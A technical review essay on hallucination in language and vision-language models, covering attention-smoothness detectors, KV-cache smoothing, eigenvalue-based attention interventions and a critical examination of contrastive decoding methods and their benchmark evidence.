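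The only consistent difference for semantic errors was in the Fiedler value, the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian, which measures how well connected the graph is. In a three-token text with links of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.05, the Fiedler value is 0.42, and it would be zero if one token had no link to the other two. Because the Fiedler value depends only on attention, a detector that uses it tests the graph's connectivity rather than its smoothness, which also depends on how similar the vectors of linked tokens are.

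Noël's detector uses only this value. It classified 71 of 80 statements correctly (88.75%), compared with 75% for a method based on the probability the model assigns to the text. Fifty of the statements were true, so labeling them all true would have scored 62.5%. Noël chose a different threshold for each subject area and doesn't describe using a separate set of statements to choose the thresholds. With so few statements, that could account for a good part of the detector's advantage.

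The effect also changes sign between models. In the GPT-2 family, semantic errors raised the Fiedler value slightly, for instance from 0.77 to 0.81. In three newer models they lowered it, for example from 0.76 to 0.73 in a small Llama and from 0.80 to 0.20 in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The detector flags high values, so in the newer models it would tend to flag true statements. The direction of the change must depend on the model, so the change can't be a general sign of falsehood.

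*Geometry of Reason* (Noël, 2026) applied similar measures to mathematical proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Noël ran seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on 154 valid proofs by people and 300 invalid ones by language models. With the best measure, layer and threshold for each model, accuracy in telling valid proofs from invalid ones ranged from 85.9% to 95.6%. When Noël chose these settings on some of the proofs and tested them on others, accuracy ranged from 82.8% to 85.9%.

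Noël changed some of the labels during the study, which makes the higher figures hard to interpret. Lean can reject a sound proof for technical reasons, such as running out of time. When the method called a rejected proof valid, Noël examined the disagreement, and relabeled between 33 and 51 proofs per model as valid. This removes only one kind of apparent mistake. For Llama 3.1 8B, treating the 39 relabeled proofs as invalid again could lower the accuracy by up to nine percentage points. In an audit of 51 relabeled proofs, two raters put about 65% in categories that Noël counts as logically sound, while 14% were incomplete proofs in which the model that wrote them admitted failure.

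The method could also be separating human from machine writing without detecting any errors. Noël tested this by deleting steps from 40 human proofs or inserting wrong lemmas. In the last layer of a small Llama model, the high-frequency ratio rose from 0.331 to 0.378. This is good evidence that errors themselves make the vectors rougher, at least in formal proofs. But the model-written invalid proofs averaged 0.450, so the edits produced only about 40% of the full difference. The rest could come from writing style, or from the model-written proofs having worse errors.

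In a practical test that avoids the difference in authorship, Llama 3.1 8B wrote 16 proofs for each problem, and Noël kept the one with the lowest high-frequency ratio. That proof was correct 34.2% of the time, compared with 29.8% for the proof to which the model gave the highest probability and 22.4% for a random choice. Combining the ratio with the model's probabilities gave 37.1%, so the ratio adds information that the probabilities don't contain.

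In the results Noël lists, valid proofs consistently have a lower high-frequency ratio than invalid ones, but the difference in the separate smoothness index changes direction. In layer 25 of Microsoft's Phi-3.5, valid proofs are much smoother than invalid ones, at 0.438 against 0.076. In layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, invalid proofs are slightly smoother, at 1.005 against 0.977. The index is defined to lie between 0 and 1, but the reported averages run from −0.144 to 1.012, so the program must have calculated something other than the stated formula.

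The signal is also much weaker in ordinary language. On 227 worked solutions to math problems in English, the method was 77.1% accurate, while always choosing the more common label would have been 76.6% accurate. On a balanced set of 106 solutions, it was 68.4% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Noël limits the claims to formal proofs and describes the method as a diagnostic that doesn't identify causes. An invalid proof presents unsound reasoning as sound, but it isn't necessarily a hallucination in the usual sense.

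### Attention after misleading context

A model's attention may also shift when its prompt contains misleading material. In *Shadows in the Attention*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) took questions from TruthfulQA and added one snippet to the prompt in each of 15 rounds. In one version, the snippets were relevant and mostly accurate, with a few subtle mistakes. In the other, they were irrelevant or misleading. Six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters answered the questions, and the researchers compared each model's attention and internal vectors in each round with those for the original question.

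Hallucination reportedly increased with added context. With irrelevant snippets, the rate reached 100% in every model by the fifth round. But rates were already between 78% and 96% after a single snippet of either kind, which suggests that the counting method was too strict. A true answer with one extra detail could be counted as a hallucination, because the method flagged an answer if its meaning was too far from a reference answer, if it contained a name or number missing from the references, or if, according to a separate language model, none of the references agreed with it.

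The data also contain a likely copying error. In rounds 7 and 15, the hallucination rates and text-quality scores for Llama 3 8B exactly match those for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters.

Attention became flatter as the context grew. In Llama 3 8B with relevant snippets, entropy was 0.62 nats higher than with the original prompt after one round and 1.46 nats higher after fifteen. Longer prompts allow higher entropy, so it would probably rise even if the snippets had no effect on truthfulness. The results also go against a simple link between flat attention and hallucination, because by round 15 entropy had risen more with relevant snippets than with irrelevant ones in all the models, yet hallucination was less common with the relevant ones.

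Wei and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from another measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of weights position by position. It is zero if the sets are identical and ln 2 (about 0.693) if they don't overlap. The measured values leveled off at about 0.69, which the researchers interpret as a threshold at which attention "locks" and hallucinations become hard to correct.

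A value of 0.69 is the top of the scale. The values were already above 0.67 after the first round, and by the last they were about 0.691 in every model tested. The lengthening prompts, which all the models shared, are a more likely cause of such uniformity across three model families than hallucination is. The paper also reports a correlation of −0.66 between this leveling-off and how easily hallucinations can be corrected, but it describes no experiment on correcting them.

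This study tests input stability only loosely, because adding paragraphs to a prompt is a large change, and a model that answers from its context should redistribute its attention when that context changes. A control with accurate snippets of the same length would show how much of the drift comes from length alone.

### Averaging the keys and values

*KVSmooth* goes beyond measuring attention by smoothing the keys and values of successive tokens in vision-language models, on the theory that abrupt changes lead a description away from the image. In a sample of 200 images, the scores of objects actually present fell over the course of the description, while those of hallucinated objects rose.

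The formula comes from a simple statistical model. Suppose each token has an ideal internal state hₜ, which differs from the previous one by a small random step with variance u. The vector that the model actually computes, oₜ, is the ideal state plus noise with variance w. If both are Gaussian (bell-shaped), the most probable hₜ is the one that minimizes

‖oₜ − hₜ‖²/(2w) + ‖hₜ − hₜ₋₁‖²/(2u)

The first term penalizes moving away from the computed vector, and the second penalizes a sudden change. Setting the derivative with respect to hₜ to zero gives

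(oₜ − hₜ)/w = (hₜ − hₜ₋₁)/u

and solving for hₜ gives

hₜ = (1 − λ)oₜ + λhₜ₋₁, where λ = w/(u + w)

This is an exponential moving average. If the noise has three times the variance of the steps, λ is 0.75. With single numbers instead of vectors, a previous state of 2 and a new value of 10 would give 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4.

KVSmooth applies the same average to each new token's key and value:

new key = (1 − λ) × computed key + λ × previous key

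new value = (1 − λ) × computed value + λ × previous value

The derivation doesn't fully justify this step. It concerns internal states, and the paper extends it to keys and values by assuming that the product of two independent Gaussian quantities is Gaussian, which is generally false. The paper also assumes small random steps, which is doubtful because the vector for "bench" should differ from the one for "a". The formula is better understood as a heuristic that needs experimental support.

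The strength of the smoothing, λ, depends on attention entropy. At each layer, the program averages the new token's entropy over the heads and compares it with the entropies in a list of 15 recent tokens, including the new one. λ is the fraction of the 15 with lower entropy than the new token, so it can't exceed 14/15, or about 0.93. The program also keeps λ within 0.2 of a preset value, which is 0.9 for LLaVA-1.5, so λ is at least 0.7 in that model. A token with a flat attention row has high entropy, so it contributes less of its own key and value to the cache. The model needs no further training, and the time per token rises from 31 to 34 milliseconds.

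The main test used 500 photographs and three open models with 7 billion parameters. F1 combines precision and recall, so it falls if a caption mentions absent objects or leaves out real ones. All the figures are percentages:

| Model | CHAIRs, unchanged | CHAIRs, fixed λ | CHAIRs, adaptive λ | F1, unchanged | F1, adaptive λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 41.8 | 36.2 | 18.2 | 77.5 | 79.2 |
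| MiniGPT-4 | 31.8 | 23.0 | 17.0 | 69.9 | 71.7 |
| InstructBLIP | 61.4 | 47.8 | 42.2 | 71.6 | 75.1 |

This is a large improvement, and the higher F1 makes it unlikely that the models just produced less detailed descriptions of each picture. The benefit of adapting λ is harder to judge because the fixed value was the one with the best F1, and stronger fixed smoothing might have lowered CHAIR further.

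On AMBER, another image-description benchmark, the share of responses with a hallucination fell in all three models, from 27.3% to 18.7% in LLaVA. But MiniGPT-4 mentioned a smaller share of the objects in the images (59.5%, down from 63.3%), and a larger share of the objects it mentioned were absent (17.8%, up from 15.3%).

Smoothing doesn't help everywhere in the model. In LLaVA, averaging only the keys lowered CHAIRs to 35.6%, and averaging attention's output instead lowered it to 33.8%. In InstructBLIP, the same two changes raised it from 61.4% to 73.2% and 84.4%, respectively. If gradual change were generally beneficial, InstructBLIP should have improved at least somewhat. KVSmooth's success depends on averaging keys and values together, and the paper doesn't establish why.

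The paper proposes that a token with a flat attention row averages over the whole context, so its vector ends up near the middle of earlier ones. Later tokens then attend to it heavily, as they would to an attention sink, and this raises the scores of objects that aren't in the picture. The evidence for this chain is thin. The paper finds a "weak positive correlation" between a token's entropy and the ranking of hallucinated objects, then says in its summary that this establishes a causal link. A correlation alone can't establish causation, and this one would also appear if entropy and the number of hallucinated objects both increased late in a description.

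The link between flat rows and sinks also needs better support. The paper reports an average cosine similarity of 0.79 between a token's entropy and the attention it later receives, and calls this a strong correlation. But both quantities are always positive, which raises the cosine similarity. Two unrelated lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 have a similarity of about 0.75. Unless the researchers first subtracted the mean from each quantity, which they don't mention, 0.79 is very weak evidence of a relationship.

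The experiments show that changing the cache can reduce hallucination, but not that high entropy caused the hallucinations. The method changes the keys and values of nearly all new tokens, which also changes many other properties of attention. A better test would apply the same amounts of smoothing to randomly chosen tokens. If that worked equally well, entropy would not be identifying the tokens responsible.

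### Eigenvalues and anchor tokens

Other researchers blame attention that is too concentrated. *Intervening Anchor Token* (2025) argues that vision-language models hallucinate when information from "anchor" tokens spreads too far and crowds out the image. Anchor tokens resemble attention sinks in that many later tokens draw on them. The paper traces attention's excessive dependence on these tokens to learned query and key matrices whose eigenvalues have a non-zero average and a "polarized" variance.

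A head's query and key matrices can be combined into one matrix W, so that the score between two tokens with vectors x and y is xᵀWy/√d. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification* (2026) uses a simplified model of a text to show how the eigenvalues of such a matrix affect attention. In a long text of T tokens, the average score that the newest token gives to the token at position i is roughly

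(i/T − 1/2) × tr(W)/√d

where tr(W) is the sum of the eigenvalues. A positive sum favors recent tokens and a negative one favors early tokens. If tr(W)/√d were 3, the average score at the end of the text would be 3 higher than at the beginning. Softmax would turn that into about 20 times as much weight if nothing else affected the scores.

The sum of the squared eigenvalues, tr(W²), affects how much the scores vary around this average. Eigenvalues of 5 and −5 have the same sum as 0.1 and −0.1, but they can produce much larger differences between tokens' scores, so that a few tokens can receive most of the attention weight. If tr(W) is close to zero and tr(W²) stays limited, the simplified model predicts nearly uniform attention.

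*Intervening Anchor Token* proposes countering this concentration with TAME, a decoding method that adjusts the variance of the eigenvalues as the model generates text. The paper reports that the eigenvalues correlate with hallucination in several vision-language models and that TAME reduces the percentage of hallucinated objects. The correlation alone can't explain why a model invents one object and correctly names the next, because the learned matrices are the same for both words. The matrices could still make some heads prone to the problem whenever a suitable anchor token appears.

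*Spectral Query-Key Product Weight Steering for Training-Free VLM Hallucination Mitigation* (2026) makes a related change permanently. It splits each head's combined query-key matrix into components and weakens the strongest ones, mainly in the middle layers. Several heads often share the same keys, so it changes only the query weights to avoid disturbing the other heads. Weakening the strongest components should reduce the largest differences in scores and so make attention flatter. If hallucination also falls, however, that might be because those components contained one harmful pattern, rather than because flatter attention is better in general.

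### Where the results conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement disappears once the different measures are side by side:

| Source | What it measures | Reported with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Variation between neighboring positions | Jagged rows |
| *KVSmooth* | Attention entropy | Flat rows |
| *Intervening Anchor Token* | Eigenvalues of the query and key matrices | Weight concentrated on anchor tokens |
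| Noël | Vectors of linked tokens | Rough vectors in invalid proofs |

*KVSmooth* uses "smooth" in two senses. It describes the effect of flat attention rows as "over-smoothed", but its remedy is more smoothing. These are consistent because the problem concerns entropy, while the remedy makes the keys and values of successive tokens more alike.

The remedy should also make attention less jagged. With λ at 0.9, the smoothed key of a new token differs from the previous smoothed key by only a tenth as much as the unsmoothed key would. Apart from the effect of position, a later query will therefore give the two neighbors much more similar scores. KVSmooth's results are compatible with Qi and colleagues' hypothesis, even though its own explanation concerns flat rows. They would also fit an explanation based on sinks, since averaging an unusual key with its neighbors could reduce the attention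 it draws and leave more for the image. Measuring the attention on the image and the jaggedness of the rows before and after smoothing would help separate these explanations.

The two measurements conflict for a uniform row, which KVSmooth would treat as risky and Qi and colleagues would expect to be safe. Both could be right about a row that combines a spike with a flat background. Suppose one token gets half the weight and 1,000 others share the rest equally. The entropy is about 4.1 nats, the same as attending equally to 63 tokens, and ρ is about 0.16, close to its value for the perfect lookup in the earlier example. A head could produce such a row by putting half its weight on an attention sink and spreading the rest over a long document.

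Flat and peaked attention rows can both do harm by giving too little weight to the relevant tokens. Attention sharpening helped in Liu and colleagues' one-bit task, except where a model focused on the wrong symbol. TAME is designed to limit concentration on anchor tokens that draw attention away from the image. Differential Transformer is less clear evidence for sharpening, since its attention may not be sharper overall. None of these results supports making every row sharper or every row flatter.

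Researchers could test whether unsmooth attention predicts hallucination independently of misplaced attention. They would label the part of the source that supports each token, then record each head's attention weight on that part and the entropy and jaggedness of its attention row. If the shape of the row no longer predicted hallucination among tokens with the same weight on the right evidence, smoothness would be only an indirect sign of misplaced attention. If it still did, the proposal would have much stronger support. Researchers would need to compare tokens from similar positions in the text and report, for each head, whether rougher rows raise or lower the risk of hallucination.

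Findings on graph smoothness also conflict. In the proofs Noël studied, valid reasoning was associated with a lower share of fast-varying patterns, whereas Cherukuri and Varshney associate hallucination with layers that pull vectors towards a common center, which should make the vectors smoother. Both could be right if smoothness is harmful only when it approaches rank collapse. The two studies may also be observing different processes, because Noël measured models reading finished proofs, while Cherukuri and Varshney mainly followed a single token's vector through the layers.

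## Contrastive decoding: comparing two sets of predictions

KVSmooth and TAME try to reduce hallucination by changing attention. Contrastive decoding usually leaves attention alone and changes the logits just before the program picks a token. At each step it compares the model's normal predictions with those of a deliberately weaker version, and favors the tokens that lose the most probability in the weaker one. If a model describes a banana as yellow mainly because most bananas are yellow, it should give the same answer when the picture is too blurred to make out. Subtracting the predictions made from the blurred picture should then leave more of what the model got from the original picture.

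### The rule and its cutoff

Li, Holtzman and colleagues introduced the method in *Contrastive Decoding* (2022) to make text more coherent, not more truthful. They subtracted the log-probabilities of a 125-million-parameter model from those of a 13-billion-parameter model in the same family, and searched for text with the largest difference. Small models produce more repetitive and off-topic text than large ones, so the subtraction should penalize such text. Human judges comparing texts for coherence preferred this method 2.6 times as often as nucleus sampling.

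Most methods aimed at hallucination use a slightly different rule:

new probabilities = softmax[(1 + α) · logit − α · logit′]

Here logit is a token's normal score, logit′ is its score in the weaker version, and α sets the strength of the contrast. An α of zero gives ordinary decoding. In terms of probabilities, the rule multiplies a token's normal probability p by (p/p′)^α, where p′ is its probability in the weaker version, and then rescales the results to add up to one.

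With α = 1, each token's new probability is proportional to p²/p′. Suppose there are only four candidates:

| Token | Normal (p) | Weaker (p′) | p²/p′ | After the contrast | With a cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.357 | 16% | 28% |
| B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.800 | 35% | 64% |
| C | 0.099 | 0.099999 | 0.098 | 4% | 8% |
| D | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 1.000 | 44% | removed |

Greedy decoding would pick A. The weaker version favors A even more strongly, so the contrast shifts probability from A to B, as intended. But it also moves D into first place. The model gave D a probability of only one in a thousand, but the weaker version's probability for D is a thousand times smaller, and ratios between such small probabilities are mostly noise.

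Li and colleagues avoid this with a cutoff, the adaptive plausibility constraint, which removes every token whose normal probability is less than a tenth of the highest one. The threshold here is 0.05, so D is removed and B leads with 64%. In one of their examples, the nonsensical token "NetMessage" had a probability of three in a billion and would have scored highest without the cutoff.

The cutoff also helps when the next token is obvious. After the token "unic", both models give a probability of about 0.99 to the token that completes "unicorn". The difference between their predictions is almost zero, so a bad continuation could easily score higher. The cutoff prevents this by leaving the correct token as the only candidate.

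As a side effect, when the top token has more than about 91% of the probability, no other token can reach a tenth of that, so sampling picks the same token as greedy decoding.

The contrast can only help if the weaker version goes wrong in the right way. Let Δ be a token's normal logit minus its logit in the weaker version. As Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, point out, the rule changes a right token's lead over a wrong one by

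α(Δ_right − Δ_wrong)

For the contrast to favor the right token, blurring the image must therefore lower that token's logit by more than it lowers the wrong token's. If it lowers both equally, the contrast doesn't change their ranking, and if it lowers the wrong token's by more, the contrast makes a hallucination more likely.

### With and without the document

In context-aware decoding, the weaker version is the same model given the same question without the document. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a document stating that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022. An early Llama model given this document still answered "Two" when asked how many times Argentina had won, which had been true when its training data was collected. "Two" is even more probable without the document, so the contrast lowers its probability and raises that of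 "Three".

They tested the method on summaries, which an automatic scorer checked for consistency with the article, and on three sets of questions. Natural Questions provides a document with the answer. NQ-Swap replaces the answer in that document with a random name, which the model should then give. MemoTrap gives instructions such as to end "Better late than" with the word "early". The table shows the scores of the largest Llama model they tested and of FLAN-T5, a model trained to follow instructions:

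| Test | Llama 30B, normal | Llama 30B, context-aware | FLAN-T5 11B, normal | FLAN-T5 11B, context-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum summaries | 47.7 | 66.4 | 29.8 | 35.0 |
| CNN/DM summaries | 76.8 | 87.8 | 90.4 | 93.1 |
| Natural Questions | 23.8 | 34.0 | 85.5 | 82.5 |
| NQ-Swap | 9.6 | 37.7 | 73.0 | 77.1 |
| MemoTrap | 25.8 | 50.6 | 82.0 | 88.7 |

The gains for Llama are large, and the comparison on the question sets is fair because both versions used greedy decoding. FLAN-T5 already relied much more on the document and gained less. With the method, it did slightly worse on Natural Questions, which was part of its training data. Like FLAN-T5, current assistants are trained to follow instructions, so the Llama gains are a poor guide to how much the method would help them.

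The method also relies on the document being right. Suppose that without the document, a model gives the true answer a probability of 0.9 and a false one 0.1, and that a mistaken document shifts these to 0.6 and 0.4. Ordinary greedy decoding would still give the true answer. With α = 1, the contrast gives 0.6²/0.9 = 0.4 for the true answer and 0.4²/0.1 = 1.6 for the false one, so the false answer has a probability of 0.8 after normalization. The contrast can therefore reduce contextual hallucinations while adding factual ones.

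Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, make this objection in general form. A positive α extrapolates beyond the model's response to the document, and the resulting error has no upper limit when memory was right. A mixture of the two sets of logits avoids this problem but corrects too little when the document is right. They argue that no fixed setting works in both cases, and they adjust the balance according to how the two sources conflict. *CoCoA* (2025) also adapts the balance to each case instead of using a fixed α. (It is unrelated to the 2026 decoder of the same name described below.)

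### Contrasting a model with its own earlier layers

*DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) takes the weaker predictions from an earlier layer of the same model, converting that layer's vector into next-token probabilities as ReDeEP does. In its example about the capital of Washington State, the wrong answer "Seattle" is about equally probable in all layers, while the correct answer "Olympia" becomes more probable in the later ones. Dividing the final probabilities by the earlier ones therefore favors "Olympia".

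At each step, the program chooses the earlier layer whose predictions differ most from the final ones, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence. When a Llama model wrote that Wole Soyinka won the Nobel Prize in 1986, its predictions for the name and the year kept changing until the last few layers, while its predictions for words such as "was" and "the" settled by the middle layers. Chuang and colleagues infer that the late changes add factual knowledge. The method takes little extra time because the model computes the earlier layers anyway.

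DoLa uses only the ratio p/p′ and the cutoff, so the normal probabilities have less influence than under the rule with α = 1. In the four-token example, B would get 54%, C 27% and A 19%, although A was originally five times as probable as C.

In its first tests, on four Llama models, DoLa improved one score on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA much more than another. MC1 is the share of questions on which the model ranks the single right option first, and MC2 is the share of probability that falls on true answers. DoLa raised MC2 by 13 to 23 points. MC1 rose from 25.6% to 32.2% in the smallest model but changed by only about a point in the other three.

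Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, found that part of this gain came from a scoring mistake. The original evaluation added up DoLa's raw scores over an answer's tokens as if they were log-probabilities, without first applying softmax. Log-probabilities are never above zero, but DoLa's raw scores can be, so a long answer could gain or lose points because of its length. Applying softmax lowered the smallest Llama's MC2 from 0.64 to 0.52.

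They then tried DoLa on ten models, choosing the settings with the best MC1 for each:

| Model | MC1, normal | MC1, DoLa | MC2, normal | MC2, DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
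| Qwen 2 7B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.46 |

The other two, Mistral 7B and OLMo 7B, didn't change. On FACTOR, which tests whether a model can choose the correct continuation of a news text, Llama 1 rose from 58% to 63%, Pythia fell from 51% to 48%, and the rest changed by at most one point. DoLa therefore mostly helps the models on which Chuang and colleagues developed it.

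Da Silva and colleagues also suggest why. In the models they examined, the probabilities of right and wrong answers stayed low through the early layers and then rose at the same layer. An earlier layer that assigns both answers similar probabilities is little help in telling them apart. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a newer variant that uses attention to choose the layer, but this can help only if some layer separates right from wrong answers.

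### Blurred images and models trained to hallucinate

*Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adds random noise to the images given to vision-language models. As the noise increased, a model shown a black banana gave less probability to "black", and eventually rated "yellow" and "green" as more likely. The noise also made models more likely to mention common objects and objects that often appear beside the ones in the picture.

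The main test was POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The correct answer is yes for half the questions, and the other half ask about absent objects. These are chosen at random in the easiest version, are common objects in the "popular" version, and are objects that often appear alongside those in the image in the "adversarial" version. With α = 1 and a cutoff of one tenth, accuracy on the random version for standard photographs rose from 83.3% to 87.7% in LLaVA-1.5, from 84.7% to 88.6% in Qwen-VL and from 80.7% to 84.5% in InstructBLIP. On the adversarial version, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose only from 79.0% to 80.9%.

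Leng and colleagues compared their method with direct sampling instead of greedy decoding. In the adversarial results, their method made LLaVA answer "yes" more often in general. The share of present objects that it recognized rose from 72.8% to 83.3%, but the share of its "yes" answers that were right fell from 83.1% to 79.5%.

Other methods weaken the model differently. *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes one that removes the image, another that adds a deceptive instruction and a third that compares different crops of the image. Self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the parts of the image that seem least informative, based on attention in the early layers.

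Researchers can also deliberately build a weaker version of the model that hallucinates. Induce-then-contrast decoding, as *DHI* (2026) describes it, typically trains a copy of the model on false statements and then subtracts the copy's predictions from the original's. *DHI* instead changes the training objective to produce such a copy from factual data. *Alleviating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Hallucination-Induced Optimization* (2024) does something similar for images. It derives a condition that a contrast must meet to work, but notes that meeting it doesn't guarantee success. Contrastive decoding normally needs no training, and training a second model gives up that advantage, which is one of the method's main attractions.

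Two methods make the weaker version by damaging attention. DeCoRe, which the survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) covers, disables the attention heads that retrieve information. *HICD* (2025) spreads attention out more evenly and subtracts the resulting model's predictions. HICD relies on flat attention causing hallucination, which is closer to KVSmooth's explanation than to the idea that jagged rows cause it. But even if artificially flattening attention makes a model hallucinate, its ordinary hallucinations may have other causes.

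### The Mirage critique

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, argue that contrastive decoding doesn't reduce object hallucination. They attribute its gains on POPE to the cutoff and a shift towards answering "yes", both unrelated to the method's purpose.

Every test used greedy decoding to isolate the shift. On the random version of POPE with standard photographs, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered yes to only 39.2% of the questions, although yes was correct for half of them. With a blurred image, the share fell to 28.2% because the blur hid some of the objects. Subtracting the blurred-image predictions therefore pushes the answers back towards yes. Visual contrastive decoding raised the share of yes answers to 46.4% and accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%.

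The same shift toward yes hurts accuracy when a model already answers yes too often. LLaVA answered yes to 54.0% of the adversarial questions from GQA, another image collection. Visual contrastive decoding raised this to 63.3% and lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%.

Yin and colleagues then tried two sham methods that have nothing to do with checking the image. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other changes the answer to yes whenever the probabilities of yes and no are close. The table shows LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on the standard photographs, in percent:

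| Method | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.1 | 85.8 | 83.6 |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 88.6 | 86.2 | 81.9 |
| SID | 87.9 | 85.1 | 82.3 |
| Sham: prompt favoring yes | 87.6 | 86.2 | 83.7 |
| Sham: close calls become yes | 89.6 | 87.3 | 83.6 |

The second sham did at least as well as both contrastive methods in every column. The pattern was similar for LLaVA-1.5-13B and Qwen-VL-Chat.

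The cutoff matters when the program samples its answers. Asked whether a picture contained a cell phone, LLaVA gave "No", the right answer, a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%. Sampling would therefore be wrong nearly one time in eleven. A tenth of 91.2% is 9.1%, so the cutoff removes "Yes" and the answer is always right. To see how much this contributes, Yin and colleagues applied the cutoff without any contrast. These are LLaVA-1.5-7B's results on GQA:

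| Method | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 83.8 | 77.3 | 75.1 |
| Sampling with the cutoff alone | 85.4 | 78.6 | 76.3 |
| Instruction contrastive decoding | 85.2 | 78.1 | 75.8 |
| SID | 84.9 | 78.4 | 76.3 |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 86.6 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Greedy decoding | 89.4 | 84.0 | 80.9 |

Greedy decoding, which is simpler and takes less compute, beat every contrastive method by several points. It also did better on captions in the CHAIR test, where 21.6% of its captions mentioned an object that wasn't in the image. Combining it with visual contrastive decoding raised that share to 25.4%, and combining it with SID raised it to 24.9%.

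The critique is convincing about what POPE scores can show, but some of its claims go too far. Yin and colleagues attribute nearly all of the gain under sampling to the cutoff. But on GQA, visual contrastive decoding beat the cutoff alone in all nine combinations of model and question type, by 0.1 to 1.2 points, and the cutoff accounted for about 70% of the contrastive method's average gain. They also put the cutoff's gain at about 2.5%, while their GQA results range from 1.2 to 1.6 points. A sham method that gets the same score as the contrast doesn't prove that the two work in the same way. Proving that requires checking whether the contrast treats hallucinated and correct answers differently.

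### Later tests of the critique

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) carried out that check in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. They took the POPE questions to which LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" and measured how far each method shifted the answer. A working method would push false yeses towards "no" more strongly than true ones. For visual contrastive decoding, the shift separated false yeses from true ones with an AUROC of 0.523, hardly better than chance, and the method moved 96.5% of the false yeses further towards "yes". Instruction contrastive decoding scored 0.639 and SID 0.691, but SID also moved most false yeses further towards "yes".

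The blurred image retained too much of the information in the clear one. A simple classifier could still detect from the model's internal vectors whether the object was present, with an AUROC of 0.777. Subtracting one set of predictions from the other tends to cancel information that is in both. Adding the same constant to the yes score for every question raised accuracy from 85.5% to 86.9%, more than any of the three methods achieved. The researchers seem to have picked the best constant on the same questions, but fitting a single number to 9,000 questions leaves little room for overfitting.

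They also tested captions on two newer models. The table shows CHAIRs, the percentage of captions with an absent object:

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Sampling with the cutoff alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

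Greedy decoding did best throughout. In both newer models, the cutoff alone did much better than the full contrastive methods, so the contrast itself made the results worse.

Bendre and colleagues also report that the methods raise the logits of hallucinated objects more often than they lower them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because only the differences between logits matter. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the token probabilities unchanged. Visual contrastive decoding does fail by this standard, since on average it shifted the logits toward hallucinated objects relative to real ones in all three models. SID shifted them modestly toward real objects in all three. In LLaVA, for example, it added 0.85 to the logits of real objects and 0.27 to those of hallucinated ones.

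*CONCOR*, from November 2026, is the nearest thing to a reply. Chen and colleagues accept that POPE and CHAIR can mislead, but their results don't support rejecting every form of contrast. They measured how often each method answered yes for objects that were present and for objects that weren't:

| Method | Yes, object present | Yes, object absent | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | 74.4% | 8.1% | 83.1% |
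| Visual contrastive decoding | 76.6% | 10.4% | 83.1% |
| SID | 78.3% | 8.9% | 84.7% |
| Instruction contrastive decoding | 72.9% | 7.0% | 82.9% |
| AvisC | 76.0% | 7.0% | 84.5% |

AvisC and SID both alter the model's representation of the image instead of the image itself. AvisC was the only method to improve on both questions about present objects and questions about absent ones, which a general shift towards answering yes can't do. SID had the highest accuracy, but it also wrongly answered yes to more questions about absent objects, so such a shift could explain some of its advantage.

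Chen and colleagues also found a new problem with caption tests. All five contrastive methods they examined made models use more descriptive words. When the researchers gave a model a more descriptive opening that mentioned no extra objects, the share of continuations that mentioned an object not in the image rose from 20.0% to 31.7%, although the continuations were equally long. A method could therefore make the right object more likely at each step and still get a worse CHAIR score because of the adjectives it added earlier.

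Their benchmark avoids this by testing a single decision. For each of 2,000 photographs, it offers five objects, at least one of which is present, and measures Δ_right − Δ_wrong before any cutoff. Some methods consistently favored the objects that were present, while others made strong corrections but also introduced more errors. A larger α multiplies all of the contrast's effects, including its errors, which helps explain why increasing α improved some methods and made others worse.

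Some newer work on other decoding methods includes the comparison that Yin and colleagues called for. For instance, *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* (2026) reports that its intervention still reduced hallucination in LLaVA-1.5 under greedy decoding.

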